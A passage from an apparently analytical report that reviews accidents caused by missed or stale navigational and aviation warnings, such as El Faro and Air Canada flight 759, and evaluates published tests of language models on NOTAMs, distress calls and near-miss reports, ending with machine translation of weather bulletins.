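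The lasting response was another kind of mark, an emergency wreck marking buoy, which can alert an officer who has not read any warnings. The international association of lighthouse authorities adopted it on a trial basis in December 2005, citing the *Tricolor* (IALA, 2005). *Wreck marking*, by Trinity House, the body that runs England's lighthouses and buoys, similarly concludes that authorities need to be able to mark a new danger quickly.

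### *El Faro*, 2015

The cargo ship *El Faro* left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015. It sailed into Hurricane Joaquin and sank near the Bahamas on 1 October, killing all 33 people aboard. The US Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017) ranks it among the worst maritime disasters in US history.

Much more is known about this crew than about the *Niki*'s because a search team recovered the ship's voyage data recorder from a depth of 15,250 feet. The recorder held more than 26 hours of data and sound, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017).

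The crew had two main sources for the storm's position and forecast track. SafetyNET delivered the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts as text to a terminal on the bridge. The other source was the Bon Voyage System (BVS), a commercial program that drew the weather on a map. Its supplier prepared data files from the same center's forecasts and e-mailed them to the captain. The officers on watch and the captain could therefore see different forecasts of the same storm.

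The map was the older of the two. According to an NTSB summary of the accident, storm information in the BVS files was typically six hours behind other sources when the supplier sent them, and it aged further until the captain downloaded the file. The center issued a full forecast every six hours, so a file was usually one forecast behind when it arrived.

The two delays added up in the captain's last download. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 1 October, he opened a file that the supplier had sent at about 11 p.m. Its storm data lagged by six hours, so they dated from about 5 p.m. and were nearly 12 hours old when he opened the file. The 11 p.m. text forecast, which had been on the bridge all night, was less than six hours old.

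A 12-hour-old file shows the storm's forecast track as well as its old position, so the captain could see where forecasters had expected the storm to be 12 hours later. The error in that expected position was the amount the forecast had changed since, plus any error remaining in the latest forecast. With a steady storm, that might be a few miles. But Joaquin kept intensifying and went further south than predicted, as Weener (2018), a member of the safety board, told Congress. The captain had also turned south to get away from it, so each new forecast tended to bring the storm closer to the ship's route.

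He made the first of these turns at 6:24 a.m. on 30 September, after discussing the storm with the chief mate over the BVS map. A minute later, the terminal on the bridge received an urgent forecast for Joaquin.

The Coast Guard's investigators concluded that neither the captain nor the deck officers knew about the lag, according to the extracts in The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*. The officers also didn't know that one of the files repeated an earlier storm track. BVS had a feature for getting newer storm data, and it could send its files straight to the bridge, but the crew used neither option.

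Some of the ship's officers did read the newer text forecasts. The recording shows that the third mate telephoned the captain at about 11 p.m. on 30 September, after reading the latest one. He had worked out that the ship would be 22 miles from the storm's center at 4 a.m., and he suggested turning south. The second mate telephoned at about 1:20 a.m. and proposed her own southern route, but the captain told her to keep to the existing course. When he came to the bridge before dawn, he remarked that he was getting conflicting reports of where the center was. They conflicted largely because one was hours older than the other.

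The NTSB lists the "use of noncurrent weather information" among the safety issues. In its finding of probable cause, the board cited the captain's insufficient action to avoid the hurricane, his failure to use the most current weather information and his late decision to muster the crew. It also blamed poor teamwork on the bridge, including the captain's failure to take his officers' suggestions seriously enough, and weak oversight by the company. The ship was already in a dangerous position, which became fatal when it flooded through an open hatch, listed and lost engine power.

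How much the stale map mattered is open to dispute. The captain had heard the newer forecast from two officers by telephone, but he was weighing a junior officer's verbal summary against a coloured map that looked up to date. Someone who knows that a map is 12 hours old has a reason to believe the officer instead. A clear label showing the age of the storm data might have persuaded him to do so, though nobody can show that it would have.

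To give ships more storm information, the board also recommended that the Coast Guard and the US weather service broadcast hurricane forecasts, the shorter advisories issued between forecasts, and urgent updates by NAVTEX and high-frequency radio in all regions, MarineLink reported.

### Two failures in aviation

Pilots receive NOTAMs, coded notices about closed runways, broken lights and similar changes. A long flight can have dozens of pages of them, most irrelevant to that flight.

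Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, Air Canada flight 759 was approaching San Francisco with 140 people aboard. The controller had cleared it to land on runway 28R. The parallel runway, 28L, had closed for the night and its lights were off. The pilots expected two lit runways, so they mistook 28R for 28L and lined up with the taxiway on the other side of 28R, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The aircraft descended to about 60 feet above the ground before it climbed away, and nobody was hurt.

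A NOTAM announced the closure on page 8 of the 27 pages that the pilots received before the flight, and a message sent to the cockpit during the flight repeated it. The safety board, which also investigated this incident, concluded that the pilots mistook the taxiway for the runway because they had reviewed the notices ineffectively and did not have the closure in mind. It also criticised the way the airline presented the information. Other causes were that the pilots were tired and had not tuned the instrument landing system, which would have shown them that they were off to one side.

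The pilots had the notice, and it was correct and current, so the failure was one of presentation and attention. Of these cases, this is the closest to the problem developers now hope to solve with text software. The board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, bring in experts on human performance to find better ways to organise and rank such information. It also asked for cockpit systems that warn pilots when they are lined up with a taxiway, which would work even if nobody had read a notice.

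On 10 January 2023, the FAA's whole NOTAM system failed. The FAA kept flights going overnight with a telephone hotline, but it could not cope with the morning traffic. On 11 January the agency halted domestic departures across the United States until about 9 a.m. Eastern time. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights and delayed roughly 10,000. The FAA later said that contractors had unintentionally deleted files while trying to synchronise the main database with its backup.

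No crash followed, partly because the failure was obvious and the aircraft were still on the ground. A ship in mid-ocean has no equivalent of a ground stop, and its crew may not notice that a feed has failed.

### Where better text processing would have helped

San Francisco looks like the case where software could have helped most. A program that knew the destination and arrival time could have put the runway closure at the top of the first page, without a language model if the closure was in a standard form. The program would still have had to rank the closure above the airport's other notices, and the pilots would still have had to remember it at midnight.

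A very simple program would have been the most useful on *El Faro*. Hurricane forecasts carry a number and a time of issue, so a program could have compared these and alerted the captain that the bridge had a newer forecast than his map. It could also have detected that two consecutive files contained the same track. Plotting the positions from the text forecast on the captain's map would have been better still, since he evidently preferred maps. It is unclear whether he would then have turned the ship.

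The *Brandenburg*'s operator needed a receiver that worked while he was listening to something else, which NAVTEX later provided. A text program might have helped the *Nicola* by comparing the broadcast position with other reports of the wreck, but only if one of them had given a more accurate position. There is no evidence that anyone misread a text in the *Niki* and *Vicky* accidents, and both ships also passed lights and buoys, so it would be wrong to count these as accidents that a language model could have prevented.

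Software could also lead to more accidents like the loss of the *El Faro*. BVS made official forecasts easier to use but delivered them late, and the captain came to rely on it more than on the originals. A shipping company that sends its fleet a daily summary written by a language model would be doing much the same. Even if the model wrote the summary in seconds, the file could still sit unopened in an inbox for hours. If the summary is well written and the broadcasts are hard to read, officers may stop reading the broadcasts.

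A program that combines the two sources automatically could replace a newer storm forecast with an older one if it keeps whichever arrived last. Suppose the 11 p.m. text forecast reaches the bridge, and a few minutes later an e-mail arrives with a map based on the 5 p.m. forecast. The program would keep the 5 p.m. forecast, and the third mate would no longer have any reason to telephone the captain. To prevent this, the program would have to sort forecasts by time of issue, which the map file may not state clearly.

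A program that hid notices could also have made the San Francisco incident worse. It might have filtered out the runway closure as irrelevant because controllers were using the other runway, and then even a pilot who read page 8 carefully would not have found it.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports show how a warning can fail, but they contain very little information about how often this happens. In the debate on the *Niki*, a member of Parliament asked how many ships had passed through the marked area in the previous month. The minister could not give a number, but his officials had counted ships that weekend and he was waiting for the result.

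A collision rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many ships passed the wreck, and even that number would not show what share of crews missed the warning. Suppose 200 ships a day passed near the *Tricolor* in the 16 days between the second collision and the third, making 3,200 passages and one collision. That result is possible if 5% of the crews, or 160, missed the radio warnings and all but one of them saw the buoys or happened to be on a safe course. It is also possible if 50%, or 1,600, missed the warnings and all but one avoided the wreck in the same ways.

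The *Brandenburg* was itself nearly one of the lucky ships. By Hapag-Lloyd's figures, the sea was 29 metres deep and the wreck rose 23.75 metres from the bottom, leaving 5.25 metres of water above it. The ship needed 6.43 metres, so it would have cleared the wreck with another 1.2 metres of tide. Investigators looked into what the radio operator was listening to only because the ship hit the wreck.

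Reports also leave out most of the warnings that worked, because no one investigates when a crew reads about a wreck and goes around it. A list of past accidents could therefore make software look better than it is. If a program prevented one event like the one at San Francisco but disrupted a routine that prevents ten others, the list would show only the benefit. Investigators also know in hindsight which of the 27 pages mattered, whereas the pilots had to find it among notices they could safely have ignored.

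None of these accidents involved AI that read a warning. They happened between 1971 and 2017, before general-purpose language models were in common use, and deleted files caused the 2023 NOTAM failure. Finding out whether an AI misreading has caused an accident since then would take a systematic search of recent investigations in several countries, including unfinished ones, and even then a case could go unrecognised. After the loss of *El Faro*, investigators could compare the forecasts the ship had received with what the officers said about them. If a language model had summarised the forecasts, investigators would also have needed the exact summary the captain saw, which a ship's recorder may not have kept.

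## Controlled tests of language models on warnings and similar messages

A limited search found no published test of a language model on navigational warnings, whether from NAVTEX, SafetyNET or the coordinators' own lists. A hydrographic office or a software company may have run one without publishing the results. Researchers have published tests on notices to pilots, spoken distress calls and reports of near misses aboard ships, which resemble warnings in some respects. *Decompose, Enrich, and Extract! Schema-aware Event Extraction using LLMs* (2024) deals with maritime reports, but one of its sample reports consists of plain sentences about authorities detaining a ship near Abbot Point, without coordinates or coded phrases.

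### Notices to pilots

Of these texts, NOTAMs are the most similar to navigational warnings. They are short, full of abbreviations, and mostly about places, times and equipment that doesn't work. In *Knowledge extraction from aeronautical messages (NOTAMs) with self-supervised language models*, Arnold, Ernez and colleagues trained models on about a million unlabelled NOTAMs, then adapted them to predict how critical a notice was and to pick out named items. Two tests from 2025 go further by requiring a model to fill in a complete set of fields. The same group in Beijing ran both, so neither is an independent check on the other.

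*Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses 12,347 aviation notices drawn at random from those issued worldwide in 2024. Dispatchers, who plan flights for airlines, chose the fields to fill in. Two of them labelled every notice independently, and a more senior colleague settled their disagreements. They entered what a dispatcher would need to know, even if the notice did not state it. For example, a notice might report that a runway's approach lights now extend only 300 metres. The correct entry is "basic approach lighting system", the class for lights extending 210 to 419 metres. A keyword rule can find the figure 300, but a programmer would have to add the table of classes.

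The two dispatchers rarely disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A field counted as correct only if its value matched the dispatchers' exactly. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for some of the systems. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano are small OpenAI models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a low-cost Google model.

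| System | Airspace | Ground facilities | Landing aids | Runways and taxiways | Flight hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 36.5 | 37.2 | 35.8 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, no examples | 58.5 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 75.8 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, five examples | 69.2 | 91.1 | 96.0 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5 nano, five examples | 75.3 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 82.9 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, five examples | 77.4 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 84.2 | 84.3 |

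Notices about landing aids, such as runway lights and radio guidance beams, are the closest match to warnings about failed lights at sea. All the language models scored about 96% on them. Airspace notices are more like warnings about areas closed for missile firings, since they combine boundaries with periods of validity, and no model scored above 77.4% on them. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to complexity. Airspace notices were about three and a half times as long as landing-aid notices, and the models had to follow an average of 7.2 instructions instead of 4.7. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the models scored higher on runway notices, which were even longer.

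Worked examples in the prompt greatly improved scores on flight hazards but barely changed those on landing aids. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 82.4% to 81.0% on runways when it got five examples. That drop may be due to chance, because the runway scores are based on about 134 notices if they come from the tenth of the data that the researchers held back for testing.

F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which is a drawback for safety work. Depending on precision, an F1 score of 77.4% could mean a recall anywhere from 63% to 100%, and even a model that scores 96.3% could have a miss rate of 7%. Liu and colleagues don't give recall for each field, so a reader can't tell how often a model omitted a closure and how often it invented one.

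The researchers measured misses more directly in a separate experiment. An expert read 500 notices and marked any information valuable for safety or efficiency that did not fit the standard fields, such as a mention of snow or a restriction on certain aircraft. GPT-4.1 nano with a single prompt found 83% of these items. Giving the same model three prompts in sequence, to look for items, interpret them and check them, raised recall to 96% but lowered precision from 89% to 84%. The researchers then added a stage in which the model criticised and merged its own findings, which raised precision to 92% but lowered recall to 93%.

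The last stage gives the best F1 but isn't obviously worth including. For every 1,000 important items, adding it would increase misses from 40 to 70 and reduce false alarms from about 183 to about 81. That is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and few navigators would put the ratio that low for wrecks.

#### Whole notices and lookup tables

*NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure, counting a notice as correct only if every field was correct. Its 10,000 notices also come from 2024, and dispatchers labelled them by the same procedure with the same agreement of 0.96, so the two datasets may overlap. The table gives the percentage of notices that were entirely correct.

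| System | Lights | Areas | Runways | Taxiways | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 37.0 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 39.6 | 42.5 |
| Small open model before training | 41.0 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| The same model after training | 62.0 | 72.5 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 85.1 | 77.0 | 91.4 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5 | 87.1 | 79.2 | 92.4 | 82.8 |

Even the best model made an error in about one in six notices, and in more than one in four of those about lights. Much of the difference between these results and the 96% for landing aids in *Knots* could come from how the researchers counted. The *Knots* prompt for runway lighting asks for eight fields. If each were right 96.3% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be right in 74% of notices (0.963^8).

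The results for areas can't be reconciled in this way. DeepSeek-R1 got 87% of area notices entirely right, while no model in *Knots* reached 78% on airspace, even when fields were scored separately. The two tests must have defined the task differently, and neither number is a reliable estimate for closed areas at sea.

The models in *NOTAM-Evolve* could also use lookup tables. The language model first queried a database of how airport facilities relate to one another, such as which lights belong to which runway. It used the answer to search tables of current airport data, and the relevant rows went into the prompt with the notice. One notice announced the closure of the airport at Choiseul Bay in the Solomon Islands without naming a runway. The model used the tables to find the runway and listed it as closed too. A system without them might report only the airport as closed, and a program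 that checked only runways would then treat the runway as open.

On average, the tables helped less than this case suggests. Liu and colleagues tested their trained model with and without the tables, and with and without a voting procedure. The voting procedure ran the model on five rewordings of each notice and took the most common answer.

| | With voting | Without voting |
|---|---|---|
| With lookup tables | 76.2% | 72.1% |
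| Without lookup tables | 74.0% | 69.0% |

The lookup tables added 2.2 points with voting and 3.1 without it, while voting added 4 to 5 points. For maritime warnings, the official list of lights could serve as the lookup table. Voting would be risky because the system has to reword each safety message five times. If "unreliable" becomes "unlit" in three of the five versions, the system will choose the wrong meaning.

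*Knots* tested another kind of vote, sampling several answers to the same text with some randomness and taking the majority. This didn't help, and on landing aids Qwen3-8B did best with the randomness switched off.

Liu and colleagues raised the small model's average score by 30.4 points when they trained it on both correct answers and wrong answers to avoid, concentrating on notices it often got wrong. When they trained it only on correct answers, its average fell from 45.8% to 21.2%. They set the training to stop once the model reached a target accuracy on the test notices, so the final score may slightly overstate its accuracy.

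#### Errors and conventions

Neither of the two studies counts errors by type, so the most common type is unknown. The descriptions suggest that models had trouble with overlapping periods, with consequences that a notice implies but doesn't state, and with "PERM", which means that a change is permanent and the end time should stay blank. A second prompt that asked the model to check one suspect field corrected some of these errors, and scores in some categories rose by up to 10 points, but it also introduced errors into some fields that had been correct.

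Some of the labels would be risky at sea. The runway lighting prompt tells the model to treat a partial failure of edge lights as a complete failure. An airline may prefer that, since a pilot who expects no lights will plan for the worst. Software that applied the same convention at sea would report the unreliable light at Archer Point as unlit. A high score on such labels shows only that the model followed the dispatchers' conventions.

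Start and end times are also easier to find in a NOTAM than in a navigational warning. A NOTAM gives them on separate lines, labelled B and C, each as ten digits for year, month, day, hour and minute. A navigational warning often gives them in the running text, as the Brazilian buoy warning does. A model's score on NOTAM times would probably overstate how accurately it extracts times from navigational warnings.

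### Distress calls in simulated radio noise

The models in these experiments received undamaged NOTAMs. *SeaAlert* (Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) tested how radio noise affects a message, but it used spoken distress calls, which are less like NAVTEX texts than NOTAMs are.

Real, labelled distress calls are hard to obtain, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 1,872 messages. Each request specified one of 12 kinds of incident, a style and a level of severity. Distress calls normally begin with MAYDAY, urgent messages with PAN-PAN and safety messages with SECURITE. Coast stations also use SECURITE to introduce spoken navigational and weather warnings. Routine messages have no codeword. In some of the more serious messages, the researchers had the model leave out the codeword or replace it with something less explicit.

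A speech program then read the messages aloud in 109 voices. The researchers added radio noise at two levels. The signal was about 16 times as powerful as the noise at the medium level and 4 times as powerful at the high level. Whisper, a speech recognition program, transcribed the recordings and got 29.6% of words wrong at medium noise and 36.2% at high noise.

Three systems sorted the results by severity. One searched for the codewords. Another was a classifier with a weight for each word, like the invented example for failed lights. The third was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that takes context into account. The researchers trained it on 1,310 of the messages and kept 281 for the final test.

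On the original text, the codeword rule was right 57.3% of the time, the word-weight classifier 68% and RoBERTa 67.6%. The methods differed much more on noisy text. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four severity levels.

| Classifier | Original text | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 0.674 | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| RoBERTa | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.595 |

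The classifier with word weights lost over a third of its score, and RoBERTa lost about a ninth. Most of the drop had already occurred at medium noise, which suggests that noise may not be the main cause. The study reports no scores for noise-free recordings, so the synthetic voices and Whisper's trouble with names and call signs could account for part of the loss.

Some serious errors don't show in the averages. Even on the original text, RoBERTa failed to recognise 14 of about 70 distress calls, and the word-weight classifier missed 11. Both found only about half of the safety messages, the class most like navigational warnings, and tended to label the rest routine. In high noise, the word-weight classifier almost stopped recognising safety messages. Its F1 for them fell from 0.66 to around 0.05, while RoBERTa's fell by only 0.09.

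RoBERTa's probabilities were also more reliable. In high noise, its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for the other classifier. An average error of 7 points would still be far too large for an operator who set an alert threshold of 1%.

#### Missing codewords and drills

At high noise, Whisper lost 27.1% of the codewords. To see how much the classifiers depended on codewords, the researchers replaced them all with a placeholder, and both classifiers did worse. RoBERTa performed about equally well whether or not it had been trained with placeholders, but the word-weight classifier did even worse without that training.

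The placeholder makes these messages somewhat easier to classify than real messages with a missing codeword. Routine messages never contained a codeword, so a classifier trained with placeholders could learn that any message with a placeholder was not routine. When a caller forgets to say MAYDAY, the message contains no placeholder.

The researchers also wrote 15 trick messages by hand. RoBERTa classified 6 correctly and the word-weight classifier 4. Both misclassified all three messages about drills and three of the four with a negation such as "no distress". Of three real emergencies without a codeword, RoBERTa missed one and the word-weight classifier missed two. Fifteen messages are too few to estimate an error rate, but the failures are relevant to warnings, whose meaning can also depend on a single negative word.

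#### Extracting the facts

GPT-4o-mini then extracted six fields from the high-noise transcripts: the ship's name, call sign, radio identity number, position, number of people aboard and type of incident. It did better than fixed patterns on every field, especially call signs, identity numbers and positions, where the patterns hardly worked.

One example was a call from the *MV Ocean Voyager*, aground with 12 people aboard. In the high-noise transcript, the ship's name appeared as "my Diversal Ocean Voyager", the call sign ABC1234 had lost a digit and a slight swell had become slight snow. GPT-4o-mini recovered the position, the identity number and the 12 people, but it gave the name as "Diversal Ocean Voyager" and joined the call sign to the identity number.

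A NAVTEX receiver prints an asterisk in place of a character it cannot read, but a speech recogniser substitutes a plausible word, so someone reading "snow" would not know that the caller had said "swell".

Atia and colleagues scored generously, accepting an extracted position if its characters were at least 70% similar to the original by a standard measure of text similarity. By that rule, 15-35.6N 145-19.7E would count as a correct reading of the Archer Point position because only one character is wrong, even though it would put the light about 1,870 nautical miles from its true place. Accuracy under this rule shows that the model found the right part of the message, but not that every digit and letter is right, which a navigator needs to know.

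The researchers also checked how well the recorded facts agreed with the noisy transcripts. Another language model, Claude Sonnet, extracted the fields again, and a person reviewed a sample of 48 messages. The results roughly indicate how much of each fact remained in the noisy transcripts, but they do not measure GPT-4o-mini's extraction accuracy.

| Field | Consistent with the record | Share |
|---|---|---|
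| Type of incident | 44 of 48 | 91.7% |
| Position | 44 of 48 | 91.7% |
| Codeword | 27 of 36 | 75.0% |
| People aboard | 35 of 48 | 72.9% |
| Ship's name | 23 of 48 | 47.9% |
| Identity number | 9 of 47 | 19.1% |
| Call sign | 8 of 48 | 16.7% |

A listener cannot guess call signs or identity numbers from context. A warning's series number is similar, and an error in it could make software cancel the wrong warning.

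#### What the invented messages can't show

The researchers' sample messages show how artificial the data are. All four ships have "Ocean" in their names, and two have the identity number 123456789, which a language model could easily restore from a damaged transcript. Three of the samples give a position, all of them on land. The *Ocean Voyager* is aground in the western suburbs of Tokyo, a fishing vessel is adrift in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles, and another is taking on water in San Francisco. A test that only compares extracted text with recorded text cannot catch these errors, though checking the positions against a coastline would have.

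The severity labels are also uncertain, because they come from the instructions to GPT-4o-mini. The fishing vessel in Los Angeles, which has lost its steering and is drifting with five people aboard, is labelled "safety", but a coastguard officer could reasonably consider it urgent. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels. GPT-4o-mini also both wrote the messages and extracted the facts, and it may extract facts more accurately from its own phrasing than from that of a frightened skipper.

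The four levels of severity were equally common in the data. Distress calls are much rarer in real traffic, so precision would be lower in use. Atia and colleagues present the work as a controlled comparison and call for tests on real radio traffic before anyone relies on such a system. The data seem adequate for this comparison, and they support the claim that a classifier that uses context handles transcription errors better than one that only weighs words.

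### Near-miss reports from eight companies

The US government has tested language models on a different kind of real maritime text, reports of near misses such as a loose ladder or a door that closed unexpectedly. Shipping companies share these reports confidentially through a programme called SafeMTS. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS Report* (2025) describes an attempt to turn them into standard fields, using 19,161 records from eight companies, covering 2020 to 2024.

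The team gave 200 randomly chosen records to maritime experts, who selected the correct values from menus, and then compared the models' answers with the experts'. Most of the published results concern causal factors, which the Bureau considered especially valuable to the companies; a record could have several. Llama 3.2 is a small Meta model, and Maverick is a later one with over 100 times as many parameters. Both received the narrative part of each report, and in the last test Maverick also received the report's title and short description.

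| Model | Help in the prompt | Possible factors | At least one match | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | None | 23 | 46–53% | 10–25% |
| Llama 3.2 | Meaning of each factor | 23 | 50–58% | 10–20% |
| Llama 3.2 | Meaning of each factor | 11 | 50–58% | 10–25% |
| Llama 3.2 | Meanings and worked examples | 11 | 56–63% | 10–25% |
| Maverick | Explanation of the task | 11 | 69–79% | 0% |
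| Maverick | Worked examples | 11, and selected high-potential near misses | 78–92% | 0% |
| Maverick, with title and short description | Worked examples | 11, and selected high-potential near misses | 83–94% | 0% |

"At least one match" is the share of records in which the model gave at least one of the experts' answers. The Bureau's list of measures doesn't define "error rate". It may be the share of unusable answers, such as factors that weren't on the menu, which would explain how Maverick reduced it to zero. It can't be the share of wrong answers, because Llama 3.2 matched none of the experts' factors in about half the records, yet its error rate was no more than 25%.

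The rows are not directly comparable. The first result comes from 132 labelled records rather than the full 200. Between the second and third rows, the team merged the 23 factors into 11, for example by combining carelessness, complacency, distraction and fatigue into "mental lapse". Having fewer factors makes a match easier even if the model's analysis of the reports is no better. The last two rows also cover selected high-potential near misses. The team refined its prompts through repeated testing and did not describe a separate set of records for a final check, so the best figures may be somewhat optimistic.

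Examples helped Llama 3.2, which had at least one match in 48% of records with one random example, 58% with two and 69% with eight. The larger model, Maverick, made a bigger difference and reached 88% in one test.

But it is fairly easy to get one match. In the completed dataset of 19,159 events, the model gave "procedural issue" as a factor in 10,093 and "equipment or material failure" in 9,844. If the experts chose each factor as often as the model did, and the two factors occurred independently, a program that gave both answers for every record without reading any would have at least one match in about 77% of records. The share would be higher if the factors tended to occur apart. The experts' proportions could be different, but a score of 69–79% should be compared with that program's score before anyone calls it good.

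"At least one match" would be a poor standard for maritime warnings, because a program could misplace two of the three buoys in the Liverpool Bay warning and still pass.

#### Coverage and accuracy

In the study, the share of records with a causal factor rose from about 2% to nearly 100%. This share measures coverage, or how often the field is filled in. Coverage can be high even when the entries are wrong, since a program that wrote "procedural issue" in every record would reach 100%.

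If the 88% match rate held for all 19,159 events, about 2,300 would have only causal factors that no expert had chosen. The model left the field blank in only two records, although the Bureau of Transportation Statistics found that many narratives lacked important details. The model might have been more useful if it had left the field blank more often, because analysts would then have known that information was missing instead of counting a wrong factor in the statistics.

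The model filled in the potential consequence field for 3,536 records, but 24.6% of those entries (about 870) were "not applicable" because the original text in that field did not describe a consequence. These records count as filled even though they contain no consequence.

The experts' labels are less certain than those for the NOTAMs. The Bureau assigned the records to experts at random but doesn't report how often two experts agreed on the same record. Identifying causes takes judgment. In a sample report about watertight doors that cut through electrical cables, the extracted factors include failure to follow procedure. But its writer recommends adding a procedure, which suggests that there may have been none to follow. If two experts would disagree about such a case, a model can't match both. The position of a wreck leaves much less room for opinion, so a model might do better on warnings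 than on near misses, and its errors on warnings would be harder to excuse.

### Comparing the tests

The table sets out the information that would matter most to someone who wanted to use a language model on warnings.

| Test | Errors by field | Misses of dangerous items | Agreement among labellers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *Knots* | Only by type of notice | 4–17% of extra important items with language models | 0.96; one expert for the extra items | None added |
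| Liu and colleagues, *NOTAM-Evolve* | Only whole notices | Not counted separately | 0.96 | None added |
| Atia and colleagues | Yes, with loose matching | 16–20% of distress calls in the original text | No human labels; one person checked 48 messages | Simulated |
| Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Mainly causal factors | Not counted separately | Not published | None added |

None of these tests gives an exact error rate for latitude, longitude and time, where a small mistake could send a ship onto a wreck. None combines real messages with errors caused by radio transmission. All use mainly English, the language of international NAVTEX and SafetyNET, so they provide little evidence of how models handle local warnings in Portuguese or Japanese. Liu and colleagues list notices in several languages as future work.

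The miss rates in the table are also far too high for a safety system. Even the lowest, 4%, is 40 times a rate of 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 messages without a miss to demonstrate. Tests with 500 notices or 281 radio messages are therefore too small to show that a system is safe, though they can show that it is inadequate.

#### Which results may be out of date

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have appeared since. *Knots* includes two generations of OpenAI's smallest model, which gives a small indication of what a newer model can change. Given five examples, GPT-5 nano scored 6.1 points higher than GPT-4.1 nano on airspace and 3.0 points higher on runways. The two models scored the same on landing aids, and GPT-5 nano did slightly worse on flight hazards.

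Similarly, a much larger model did no better than a small one. In an experiment that varied the field names, the full version of GPT-4.1 scored between 94.8% and 95.6%, while the nano version scored between 95.5% and 96.2%. The remaining errors may therefore come from ambiguous notices or from the labelling conventions. If so, a better model would make little difference unless the prompt explained the conventions more clearly.

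Llama 3.2's results on near misses are probably the most outdated, since Maverick did better in the same study. The failures on drills may also be outdated, because Atia and colleagues tested only RoBERTa and the word-weight classifier on those messages. A current language model would probably interpret "this is an exercise" correctly, though this would need checking. Scores for whole NOTAMs have likely risen too, particularly for long notices with many conditions.

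Newer models can't recover information that is no longer in the message. In the noisy transcripts, only 8 of 48 call signs still agreed with the record. A better model might leave the missing characters blank, which would be an improvement, or it might guess them more convincingly. None of these tests measured which of these happens.

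## Machine translation of weather and navigational warnings

International warnings are broadcast in English, so coordinators may need to translate the reports they receive, and some crews need the broadcast translated. Coastal states also publish local warnings and Notices to Mariners in their own languages, and a hydrographic office that charts foreign waters, such as UKHO, has to read those notices to keep its charts correct.

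The systems described here translate weather bulletins, so their results should apply fairly well to the METAREA forecasts that ships receive. The results are a weaker guide to navigational warnings, which are just as terse but contain terms such as "racon" and "south cardinal" that may be missing from the training data of a weather translation model.

### Canada's METEO system

Canada publishes its forecasts in English and French. In the mid-1970s, a junior translator who worked on weather bulletins asked for help from TAUM, a machine translation group at the University of Montreal. TAUM built METEO, which translated English bulletins into French and went into service in March 1977. In 1981, the federal Translation Bureau formally adopted it in place of its junior translators, but senior translators kept revising the output.

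METEO was rule-based. Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005) describe roughly three steps: dictionary look-up, syntactic analysis and light generation. The invented forecast "heavy rain Tuesday" illustrates them. A general dictionary has several French words for "heavy", but a weather dictionary can list only "fort", the one used with rain. Syntactic analysis identifies "heavy" as describing "rain" and "Tuesday" as the time. To generate the French, the program puts the adjective after the noun and gives it a feminine ending because "pluie" is feminine, which gives "pluie forte mardi".

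Programmers could write rules for METEO to translate most forecast sentences because forecasters use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns. They ask no questions and rarely use pronouns that refer back to an earlier sentence. When a sentence didn't fit the rules, METEO left it for a translator. This form of abstention is safe because the person revising the text can easily see that a sentence is missing.

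The same approach worked less well on harder texts. TAUM's next project, on aircraft manuals, produced translations that evaluators rated at about 80% of the level of human ones, but in the test it failed to translate about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries. METEO, by contrast, was translating more than 45,000 words a day after twenty years in service, and translators needed to change very little. The Bureau measured quality by counting their edits. This count reflects the translators' workload well but the danger of errors poorly, because restoring a missing "not" and correcting an article each count as one edit.

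Canada was slower to automate the translation of its weather alerts. In 2005, *The Long-Term Forecast for Weather Bulletin Translation* reported that translators still did this by hand. An undated request for information on CanadaBuys, the government's procurement site, describes a later arrangement. Alerts can include free text written by a meteorologist in English or French. A program drafts the translation, and translators on duty day and night correct it before the alert goes out. Both versions have to be of equal quality and appear at the same time, so the alert is held in both languages until the translator has finished.

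Navigational warnings contain both kinds of text. A METEO-style program could probably handle LIGHT UNRELIABLE and the position at Archer Point, but a person would have to translate many of the amplifying remarks.

### How the US National Weather Service trained its models

The US National Weather Service (NWS) translates its products with neural models, which learn from examples and produce a translation for any sentence. From 2014, volunteer teams of bilingual forecasters translated the products on top of their normal duties. The agency set up a translation programme in 2021, tried a Google model, and then chose the company LILT. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025) describe the work in detail in *From Binary to Bilingual*. Several of them work for the agency and one group of contributors comes from LILT, so this is the developers' own account.

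The first pilot took place at the forecast office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which has translated weather products for over three decades. LILT's model was trained on pairs of English and Spanish hurricane products from 2017 to 2020, then drafted new translations for the forecasters to correct. Whenever a forecaster changed a word, the model immediately revised the rest of the sentence to fit. Other reviewers checked the finished text. The system stored each approved sentence and reused it whenever exactly the same English sentence reappeared.

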